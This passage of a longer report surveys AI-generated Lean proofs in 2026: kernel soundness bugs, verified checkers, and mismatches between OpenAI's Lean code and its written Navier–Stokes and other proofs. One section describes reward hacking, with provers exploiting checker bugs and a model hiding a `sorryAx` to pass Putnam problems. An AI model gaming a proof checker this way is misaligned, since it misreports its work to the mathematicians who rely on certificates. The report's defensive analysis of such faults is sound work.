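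The comparison is rough, because the projects count differently and hard theorems need longer proofs. The Fermat code also includes about 2.5 million lines of automatically generated boilerplate. Without them, the average falls to about 19 lines, still nearly three times Mathlib's. Roughly 7 per cent of the remaining lines come from early attempts that failed. The code is a little over five times the size of Mathlib but takes nearly 20 times as long to compile. Aryal's comparison of OpenAI's proofs with Mathlib suggests that they are also longer than necessary, since it found many unnecessary intermediate claims. Anthropic itself says that the Fermat code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

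Still, the claim that nobody can build on such code is too strong. In Anthropic's announcement, Buzzard said the Fermat proof showed that AI formalisations are "now robust enough to be built upon", since its later theorems rest on many layers of earlier ones. Six weeks later he signed the essay that says the same code has little lasting value. The two judgements are compatible, because a proof can be solid enough to support further proofs even if few people have a reason to use it.

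The moonshine projects are better evidence, because outsiders used the code. Within weeks of its release, *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* imported Axiom's library unchanged and used one of the library's theorems to remove its own last remaining hypothesis. This required understanding the theorem's statement, but not reading its proof. Axiom's next release, *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, presents 16 million lines based on a standard online reference for algebraic geometry as a reusable library. Every declaration links to the passage it formalises, which should make it much easier to find out what a definition is supposed to mean, though someone still has to compare the definition with the passage.

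Reuse also creates problems that a compiled proof does not reveal. The library containing V♮ was written for older versions of Lean and Mathlib than Axiom's library, so Guu first had to update it. His theorem now depends on that modified copy. Whenever the original changes, someone has to decide whether to update the copy, and then check that the definitions still mean the same thing. Guu calls the unchecked meanings that build up in this way semantic debt. Lean listed every `sorry` that the volunteers on the Liquid Tensor Experiment still had to replace with a proof, but it does not list definitions that nobody has checked.

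## Faults found in Lean's checker in 2026

The Fermat and classification certificates are only as reliable as the programs that checked them. In the summer of 2026, shortly before and during Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, people, often with help from AI models, found several faults that let Lean accept false proofs.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, an attack on AI-generated proofs, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call this the "summer of Lean soundness bugs" and credit the phrase to Terence Tao, but the article they cite is Hales's guest post on Tao's blog. In February, months before these faults became public, Tao himself had warned about malicious metaprogramming and misstated theorems.

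### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it.

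The disproof was invalid, so it is not evidence for or against the conjecture. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the same method would have worked for any theorem. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

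De Moura traces the mistake to how the kernel handles nested inductive types. The definition of an inductive type lists the ways to build an object of that type. For example, a tree can be defined as a point with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is nested because the smaller trees are inside another type, the list. The kernel converts a nested definition into a simpler one, and in some cases this conversion dropped part of the original before the kernel had checked it. De Moura describes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

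Nanoda did check that part, but an older version had an unrelated bug. The disproof used an expression that Lean never inspected and the old nanoda wrongly accepted. The nanoda bug was already public and had been fixed about a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kumar was publicising his company, which uses a different proof checker that he co-wrote. He wasn't trying to fool anyone for long, and anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell that he had cheated. But a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts far more suspicion than an obscure lemma in a large library would.

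### Other faults that summer

Three days before Kumar's disproof appeared, Lean (2026) released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only malicious code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such code already had cruder ways to cheat. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught.

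According to Lean's release notes, nanoda also accepted a false proof that relied on one of the kernel faults fixed in August. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it has to limit what anyone can extract from a proof. For example, either 0 or 1 can be used to prove that some number is less than 2. If Lean let people extract the number from the proof, they could prove that 0 equals 1. The kernel failed to enforce this limit in one situation. Lean's developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, does not have this bug. Another fault fixed in August came from the way the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons.

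A fault outside the kernel can also make a false proof look checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with the usual blue check marks beside it. While experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6, the security company had found a bug in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the bug.

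### Why AI provers make these faults more serious

An honest author would have been very unlikely to run into the Collatz bug. The part of Lean that turns source text into proof terms rejects the faulty definition, so it can reach the kernel only through metaprogramming. Even then, the bug would also have to supply the exact step missing from the author's argument.

An AI system trained by reinforcement learning may receive a reward whenever Lean accepts its proof. If nothing else affects the reward, a false proof that passes earns the same reward as a real one. A bug that lets the system prove `False` earns even more, because it works on every problem, including those too hard to solve honestly. Training can therefore favour a system that searches for bugs, even if nobody intended this. De Moura warns in the slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that "Reinforcement learning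 agents will exploit every shortcut."

There is little evidence so far that AI systems exploit bugs in Lean's kernel without being asked. Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in December that he had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. The closest case is the DeepSeek model that passed 19 Putnam problems with a hidden `sorryAx`, but it relied on a missing warning rather than a kernel bug. Max, who co-wrote the LessWrong post, raises the possibility that OpenAI's models found some of the reported bugs by cheating during training, but de Moura's description of Selsam's work suggests a deliberate search for bugs.

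Max and his co-author, Thomas, have bet $256 on whether an AI-generated false proof will fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it for 48 hours or more before anyone finds the flaw. The flaw may be in the formal statement or in Lean itself. Max expects such a proof within the year because training tends to produce models that cheat and models keep improving.

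Thomas, who reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs and more cheating. He is betting against Max because he thinks a cheat that gets past the kernel will look wrong when people inspect it in other ways. For example, writing out Kumar's faulty definition as ordinary Lean source immediately produces an error. But Thomas worries about a small exploit buried in a huge proof, because people can't read 13 million lines as closely as a short file and would have to rely on automatic tests like this one.

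### Comparator and independent checkers

De Moura's slides illustrate comparator with a small challenge and its solution:

```
-- the challenge
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry

-- a solution
def large : Nat := 38
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := by decide
```

The challenge is to provide a number and a proof that it is greater than 37. Comparator processes the solution in a sandbox and exports the resulting definitions and proof terms to a plain data file. It then compares the file with the challenge, without loading the solution's compiled code.

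The export contains nothing for the computer to run, so code hidden in the solution can't tamper with the kernel that checks the export unless that code escapes the sandbox. This is why Hulin's bug did not affect comparator.

The Collatz bug did, as Lean's release note acknowledges, because the faulty definition was part of the exported data. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming instead. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to recognise a bad definition wherever it comes from.

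An independent checker can catch a kernel mistake that it does not share. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, doubted how much this helps. He knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel accepted, and he compared storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that then breaks down as well. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every bug Selsam found. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz disproof.

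Still, independent checkers protect less well against a prover that searches for bugs than against honest mistakes. An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger a bug in each of two programs, but a prover looking for bugs can combine them, as the Collatz disproof did. Separate programs can also share a bug. Lean4lean had the official kernel's Collatz bug because it copied the kernel's treatment of inductive types. DeMillo and Lipton blame nanoda's failure on "shared architectural blind spots". That is wrong for the Collatz disproof, where the two bugs were unrelated, but it fits the August fault better, since Lean and nanoda accepted the same false proof there.

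Paulson's main objection is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and HOL Light construct inductive types outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a programming mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Lean builds these types into its kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was. Paulson recommends HOL Light, which Hales used for most of Flyspeck, or Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light. Lean's developers are now simplifying their kernel.

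### Checkers that come with a proof

Using more checkers makes it harder to find a false proof that passes them all, but doesn't rule one out. Breitner wanted a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. On 30 July he asked Claude to start writing a program that would justify each step of its checking in set theory. The program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

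He then supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker whose correctness proof covers every run in advance. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, the model assigns a set to each Lean statement, and any proof of the statement must correspond to a member of that set. The model assigns the empty set to `False`, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it.

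This means that con-leche itself has no programming mistakes like the Collatz bug, provided that its correctness proof is sound. Claude wrote that proof, and Lean's official kernel checked it. That check is partly circular, because a faulty kernel could have accepted a faulty proof. The circularity would matter only if the proof happened to rely on a kernel bug, and other checkers can test the proof too. As with any Lean theorem, people also have to confirm that the correctness theorem means what they think it means.

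The correctness proof does not cover the software that turns con-leche into a running program. A bug there could produce a wrong answer even if con-leche's source code is correct, and the Trail of Bits discovery shows that Lean's supporting software contains bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's method. A false proof would probably have to exploit faults in two separate sets of supporting software to pass both checkers.

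Lean version 4.35.0, which de Moura described in October, includes con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. One command runs all four on an export, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran con-leche and con-ron on the Riemann proof in November.

Mario Carneiro is separately trying to verify lean4lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about the project, reports that the work had already exposed one soundness bug while still unfinished. De Moura says that completing the proof for inductive types would also have exposed the Collatz bug.

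None of these programs can detect a misleading theorem statement, such as Karazoupis's trivial version of Goldbach's conjecture.

### Does checking the checker ever end?

DeMillo and Lipton argue that formal verification hides the need for trust instead of removing it. In their account, a person who accepts an AI-generated Lean proof has to trust the language model, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which showed that reading a program's source code is not enough to trust the program, because the compiler may have altered what it does. They also object to the Lean website's claim that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", and the Collatz bug shows that their objection is right.

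Their list of what must be trusted is too long, though. Lean's check does not depend on where a proof came from, so nobody has to trust the language model, and the translation into Lean has to be trusted only for the formal statement. Con-leche and con-ron greatly reduce the trust needed in the kernel and its compiler.

Hales responds to doubts about Lean's logic by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner translates ordinary set theory into a type theory similar to Lean's, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with the added assumption that certain very large infinities, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. Hales takes this as some reassurance that mathematicians can move between the two foundations.

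Later work showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. But two systems can both be consistent and still prove different theorems. For example, if ordinary set theory is consistent, adding the false axiom "ordinary set theory is inconsistent" produces a system that is still consistent but proves a false statement.

*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) rules out this kind of disagreement for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Lean's logic proves such a statement exactly when set theory with those cardinals does, so someone who accepts that set theory has no additional reason to distrust Lean's logic about them.

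Some doubt remains even when a checker has been proved correct. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so con-leche's correctness proof must assume that its underlying set theory is consistent. Computers can also malfunction. Both are much weaker reasons for doubt than a known kernel bug. The new checkers are an answer to most of DeMillo and Lipton's argument as it applies to the formal statement, but people still have to check what that statement means.

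DeMillo and Lipton also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", where one false lemma in a shared library could make every later theorem provable. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so Mathlib is very unlikely to contain a contradiction. But de Moura mentions one project with over 50 million lines of Lean, about 20 times the size of Mathlib, and says the current way of running external checkers does not scale to projects that large. Until it does, some of the largest AI-generated libraries may depend on the official kernel alone.

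## The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026: a Lean proof that differs from the written one

Better checkers make Lean proofs more reliable, but they don't check the written proof that comes with the code. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof of a theorem that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. A month later Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two proofs do not match.

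### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For an incompressible fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, on which an outside force f acts, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = ν∆u + f,  ∇ · u = 0.

The first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves, and ν∆u is the friction between neighbouring parcels. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. Either a proof that it does (statements A and B) or a case where it breaks down (statements C and D) can settle the official problem.

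OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found a breakdown in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then produced the Lean proof in another 17 hours. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about whether the system benefited from his unpublished work.

In the theorem, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it within a bounded region. Its speed becomes infinite at time 1, although its total kinetic energy stays bounded. The theorem proves statement C, about fluid in infinite space, and a variant proves statement D, about fluid in a periodic box.

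OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the 166-page written proof, constructs a vortex that shrinks as it spins faster. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the vortex's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. Its speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h). The energy is roughly the volume times the square of the speed, or τ^(1/2−3h), so the energy in the vortex falls to zero even as the speed becomes infinite.

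Writing down a flow that blows up is easy, because any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if the force f is chosen to balance them. Normally that force becomes infinite too. OpenAI's construction adds rings of small ripples around the vortex. Their motion carries momentum in and out, which cancels the infinite part of the force and leaves a smooth force.

Anyone who reads the Lean statement therefore has to check the conditions on the force, because the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless if the statement let the force become infinite at a single moment. CodeKK's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, a copy of the description that accompanies OpenAI's code, says in prose that the Lean theorem gives smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. OpenAI also supplied instructions for checking the proof with comparator.

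Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported on the day of the release that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong, but several found the written version almost unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR, "The paper is not written for humans". Mathematicians were trusting the theorem largely because of the Lean proof, but they were trying to learn from a written proof that differed from it.

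### Where the two proofs differ

Bastounis and colleagues give two examples. One concerns Lemma 8.6, which solves an auxiliary equation on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. Given a function F with average zero, the lemma finds the function φ whose rate of change in the direction (√2 − 1, 1) is F. It also bounds the size of φ and its derivatives by the size of F and its derivatives:

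| | To control m derivatives of φ, the estimate uses |
|---|---|
| Written proof | m + 4 derivatives of F |
| Lean proof | m + 5 derivatives of F |

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both proofs split F into waves, each with a pair of integers k = (k₁, k₂) as its frequency. To get φ, they divide the size of each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, apart from a constant factor. This number can be small, such as about −0.03 for k = (12, −5). For nonzero k, its absolute value is never less than a fixed positive multiple of 1/(1 + |k|), so dividing by it multiplies the wave's size by at most a constant times |k|. Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies the size by at most a further constant times |k|ᵐ.

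Each derivative of F that the proof can bound recovers one power of |k|. The written argument uses m + 4 derivatives, which makes the waves shrink like 1/|k|³, and in two dimensions a sum of such terms is finite. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, so it needs one more derivative.

The mismatch affects only how the theorem is proved. The Lean estimate is weaker than the written one, but it is enough to complete the Lean proof. The written estimate is also sound, since the count above essentially proves it. Still, a reader can't assume Lean has confirmed Lemma 8.6 as printed.

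The other example comes near the end of the proof, where OpenAI has to show that any other smooth solution with bounded energy, under the same force and from the same start, would agree with the constructed flow until that flow blows up. Otherwise, a different solution might stay smooth for all time. The written proof shows that the difference between two such solutions is zero. Along the way, it bounds the effect of pressure in a large region in terms of the size of this difference there. In Lean, the bound also depends on how steeply the difference varies.

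The arguments behind the two bounds differ too. The written proof cites a theorem about Riesz transforms, operators that recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof combines an easier case of that theorem with another standard inequality. A paper can cite a book for a hard theorem, but a complete Lean proof has to include its proof or import it from a library. This may be why the AI system used a different argument.

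Both differences are matters of detail, and in each case the Lean code has a recognisable counterpart to the written step. They show that Lean did not check the paper line by line, but two examples from 166 pages are too few to show how far the proofs diverge overall. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. From a preliminary look, they also expect substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

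OpenAI describes the code as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers. This is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but it will mislead a reader who takes it to include every numbered lemma.

### Finding a proof and translating a text

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In the first, the formal statement is fixed and the AI system must find a Lean proof of it, using a written proof as a guide. In the second, it must translate a whole text so that every definition, theorem and argument keeps its meaning.

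They illustrate the difference with the school-level theorem that if x ≥ −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0. Their deliberately faulty written proof relies on factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being non-negative. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. The factors are not both non-negative either, because x − 1 is negative when x < 1.

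They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean. It found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A proof of this kind can be very short:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The line beginning `have` gives the correct factorisation, and the last line uses the fact that neither a square nor x + 1 is negative. Lean's acceptance shows that the theorem is true. Someone who had seen only the faulty written proof and the news that "the proof compiles in Lean" would believe that the cubic equals (x − 1)(x + 1)².

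Any proof that Lean accepts completes the first task, even one that differs from the paper's. The task is therefore a good way to establish theorems, but it doesn't work well for finding errors in papers unless someone records where the system had to depart from the text, as Axiom did for the classification of finite simple groups.

As a middle course, a team could settle on formal statements of all the numbered lemmas in a paper, as Flyspeck did with its 700, and let the AI system prove each one by any method. The paper's own proof of a lemma might still be wrong, but readers could safely cite the lemma. OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't make Lemma 8.6 safe to cite, because it proves a different estimate.

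### Why no program can translate every text

The second task, faithful translation, is hard, and Bastounis and colleagues prove a theorem about its limits. They start from a definition that might appear in a textbook, whose author lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in a fixed number of variables and picks one, p. The author then defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that obviously (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

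The remark makes sense only if N exists. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so no n lacks a solution and N is undefined. A Lean translation still compiles, and gives the remark a meaning it didn't have, because `sInf`, the usual Lean function for "the smallest element of a set", returns 0 for an empty set of natural numbers. That makes N = 0 and r = 1, and the identity becomes 4 = 4.

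A faithful translator would have to notice that N doesn't exist and decline to translate. To show how hard this can be, Bastounis and colleagues use a standard hierarchy that sorts questions by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for all". The halting problem, which asks whether there is a step at which a given program stops, is on the first level, and no program can answer it correctly for every case. Whether N exists is a second-level question, because it asks whether there is an n such that, for all x₁, …, x_k, the polynomial is not zero.

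They prove that with nine or more unknowns x₁, …, x_k, this question is as hard as any on the second level. No program can always answer it, even if it could consult a solver for the halting problem. They construct equally simple-looking sentences for every higher level by adding more alternations to the definition of N. A translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a correct refusal would have to settle all of them, so its task is harder than any problem at a finite level of the hierarchy.

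They also express this through the Solvability Complexity Index, which counts how many successive limits an algorithm needs. The halting problem needs one, because an algorithm can run the program for longer and longer, answering "no" until the program stops and "yes" from then on. Its answers eventually settle on the right one, but if the program never stops, there may never be a point at which the algorithm can confirm that "no" is final. The existence questions at level l need l limits, and no finite number is enough for all levels together.

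The theorem rules out only a perfect translator that decides every case by itself, so it limits ordinary translation much less than the slogan "harder than the halting problem" suggests. Human translators who had to decide every case by themselves would face the same difficulty. The halting problem doesn't prevent people from proving that particular programs stop. Similarly, a textbook that defines a number as the smallest of its kind will usually prove that such a number exists, or the proof will be easy, and Lean can check the proof once someone supplies it. If existence is in doubt, a translator can state it as a hypothesis ("suppose that such a number exists") or ask the author.

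The theorem doesn't explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof either. Lemma 8.6 unambiguously specifies m + 4 derivatives. GPT-6 Astra could have proved that estimate, but Lean accepted the main theorem without it. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed ChatGPT to the lemma and asked about discrepancies, it identified the extra derivative in under four minutes. Checking such comparisons by hand took them much longer.

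Actual attempts at translation are better evidence of how often it fails. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had turned 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. It relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one book in which Meta counted 56 per cent of the target statements as formalised. He could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. Lean experts spotted such errors quickly, which suggests that they were ordinary mistakes and did not arise from undecidability.

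### What supports the written proof

The Lean proof strongly supports the Navier–Stokes theorem, provided that the Lean statement matches the official problem. Bastounis and colleagues do not dispute this, but they argue that the written proof should go through the same peer review as any other, because people will learn from it, cite its lemmas and adapt its methods.

Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, soon began to work through OpenAI's paper in detail. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), they rewrote the construction of the main vortex more readably and added a simpler model to explain how its core works. They claimed no original mathematics. That part alone takes about 180 pages, more than OpenAI's whole paper. *Part II* (2026) covers the ripples.

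On 27 November they followed these with *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), a self-contained proof of the theorem. It removes several stages of OpenAI's construction and replaces an infinite series of corrections to the main flow with a finite procedure. Lei and Ren also show that the outside force can be as small as one likes if the fluid starts out moving. That month, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a blow-up with no outside force.

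This work supports the written argument in a way that the certificate could not. Lei and Ren present their changes as simplifications and sharper estimates, not as repairs. Two people who understood the construction well enough to shorten it would have had a good chance of noticing a serious mistake. Close work on the argument also produced a better proof, as it did in the Liquid Tensor Experiment. But Scholze's volunteers did that work in Lean, so the same effort tested his manuscript and produced the certificate. For Navier–Stokes, people had to start again from the text after the certificate was finished.

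A paper that uses only the blow-up theorem can rely on the Lean certificate. If it also uses the four-derivative estimate from Lemma 8.6, at least one of its authors needs to have read the half-page written proof, because the corresponding Lean theorem proves the estimate only with five derivatives.

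## OpenAI's paper releases of August and October 2026

The Navier–Stokes proof was famous enough that specialists began to rewrite it within weeks. OpenAI released many of its other results in batches, ten on 1 August 2026 and several hundred on 6 October. Few of these are likely to get readers as careful as Lei and Ren, so people have to rely more on the Lean code, if it exists.

### The ten results of August

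OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presents results in fields ranging from high-dimensional geometry to quantum complexity. An internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised the results in Lean.

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that the ten main Lean files contain no `sorry` and declare no axioms of their own. OpenAI supplied challenge files for comparator and listed twelve main results by their exact names in the code, so readers knew which twelve formal statements to compare with the manuscripts.

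Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, asked how much of this work people had checked by the end of August. They examined 18 assessments from a review project, between one and three for each of the ten results, but did not reconstruct the proofs themselves. The word "human" in the title slightly overstates people's role, because the project also accepted AI-led reports if a person checked them and took responsibility for them.

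The assessments report no confirmed error in any main result, but the reviewers did very different amounts of work. The first result describes how fast the Cohn–Elkies bound on the density of sphere packings shrinks as the dimension grows. One reviewer recalculated its central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e), or about 0.6044, and got the same value. The reviewers also checked signs and normalisations but did not rederive all the estimates.

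Another result is the construction of a non-sofic group, one that finite permutations cannot approximate. The proof uses several published theorems, and one reviewer stressed that their conventions have to match those of the new argument. Three reviewers accepted the mathematics behind the lower bounds on the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant, but wanted the manuscript to separate its new constructions more clearly from established methods.

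### A missing bar and a compressed proof

A reviewer raised what looked like a serious objection to a result about quantum games. In these games, the players play n rounds at once, and one lemma uses this condition:

(1/(n − |D|)) · Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ, where the sum runs over all rounds i outside D.

Wᵢ means the players win round i, and the bar means they don't. The condition says that if the players win every round in the set D, their average chance of losing a remaining round is more than δ. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the condition referred to winning instead of losing and the lemma looked false. The project withdrew the objection after checking the typeset page.

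This result had a Lean certificate all along, but the certificate supported the theorem and not necessarily the printed lemma, as with Lemma 8.6 in the Navier–Stokes paper.

The most serious remaining reservation concerns the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which limits the volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. In the plane, the maximum area is 4.5. Two reviewers read OpenAI's proof of the general bound, and neither found an error. One asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to check.

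Sienicki and Sienicki classify the verification of this proof as incomplete. That is fair for the written proof, which compresses some steps. But the theorem also has a Lean certificate, so those steps are no reason to doubt the bound if the formal statement matches the conjecture.

Later research supports some of the August results with different proofs. OpenAI proved that it is hard to find the lattice point closest to a given target in n dimensions, or even one whose distance from the target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the minimum. Sienicki and Sienicki report that Song has since proved this for the much larger factor n^(1/8−ε). Any method that achieved the smaller factor would also achieve the larger one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, provided that both use the same definitions and assumptions.

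The support is weaker for OpenAI's disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that for a certain class of groups, an algebra built from a group determines the group. With help from GPT-5.6 Sol, Zhou found two different groups with the same algebra. This confirms that the conjecture is false but does not give an infinite family of such groups, as OpenAI's theorem does.

The reference site MathWorld added the August results to eleven of its entries within about six weeks. This is evidence that the results entered the literature quickly, but not that anyone had checked them. Howlett reported on 6 August, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that some mathematicians were unhappy with OpenAI's approach.

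### What the October figures count

On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

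Published figures for the release differ, partly because they are counts of different things. The French site Actu Alt Plus gave a figure in *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) two days after the release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer published their analysis, *On mass-produced math* (2026), on 10 October, and Buzzard gave his figures on the Xena blog on 12 November.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
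| 722 | Manuscripts in the first release | OpenAI's repository |
| 372 | Problems, each with one or more manuscripts | The same |
| About 234 | Problems that OpenAI claims to have solved fully (63 per cent of 372) | Leech and colleagues |
| About 156 | Problems with a complete Lean certificate (42 per cent of 372) | Leech and colleagues |
| 162 | "Manuscripts" verified in Lean | Actu Alt Plus |
| About 325 | Papers with some Lean code (45 per cent of 722) | Xena |
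| 290 | Theorems with Lean code | Xena |

The figure of 372 therefore overstates the number of solved problems. OpenAI claims only special cases for another 27 per cent of them. The model had also tried many more problems, about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

The 162 is probably a count of problems that people have misreported as a count of papers. It is 44 per cent of 372, close to the 42 per cent that Leech and colleagues give, but only 22 per cent of 722. Buzzard's figures are higher partly because they include code that covers only part of a paper. OpenAI had also promised to keep adding formalisations, so the number may have grown by November.

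### When the code proves a different theorem

Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had supplied code to go with each paper but never claimed that the code stated the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished.

His example is paper 194, on Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960. It concerns multiplicity, which measures how complicated a geometric object is at a point. A smooth point has multiplicity 1. The curve y² = x³ has a sharp cusp at the origin, where its multiplicity is 2 because the lowest-degree term in the equation is y². Algebraists describe an object near a point by a local ring. Lech conjectured that the multiplicity cannot go down when one local ring extends to another in a well-behaved way, called flat. For instance,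 any flat extension of the cusp's ring should have multiplicity at least 2.

The paper claims to prove this for all dimensions and with no restriction on the number systems involved. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement in itself, but the corollary isn't Lech's conjecture.

The usual automatic tests would not reveal that the conjecture itself has no certificate. The code could even pass comparator, because OpenAI's own challenge file states the corollary. A challenge file written by a trusted outsider, as Rute proposed, would expose the gap. Without one, someone has to compare the Lean file with the paper to find it. A mathematician who wants to use the conjecture then has to referee the rest of the written proof.

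Other papers have similar gaps. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis also lacks the main theorem. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of the 372 problems and found a clear case in a paper about mutually unbiased bases, which are sets of quantum measurements that give no information about one another. The paper claims that the maximum number of these bases in dimension six is three, but the Lean code proves only that it is at most five. The stronger claim depends on an ordinary floating-point calculation, with error margins that the paper proves by hand.

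A formal statement can also be close to the paper's theorem and still omit a condition. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, give the example of a manuscript whose theorem requires a two-dimensional complex, a shape assembled from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version leaves out "two-dimensional", as OpenAI acknowledges in its notes on the code. Dropping this condition makes a theorem about every two-dimensional complex more general, but it weakens a theorem that a two-dimensional complex with some property exists, because an example in any dimension would then be enough.

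OpenAI's catalogue can also list less than the code covers. Xie found that it omitted a formalisation of Naimark's problem, a question about algebras of operators, although the documentation reported full coverage.

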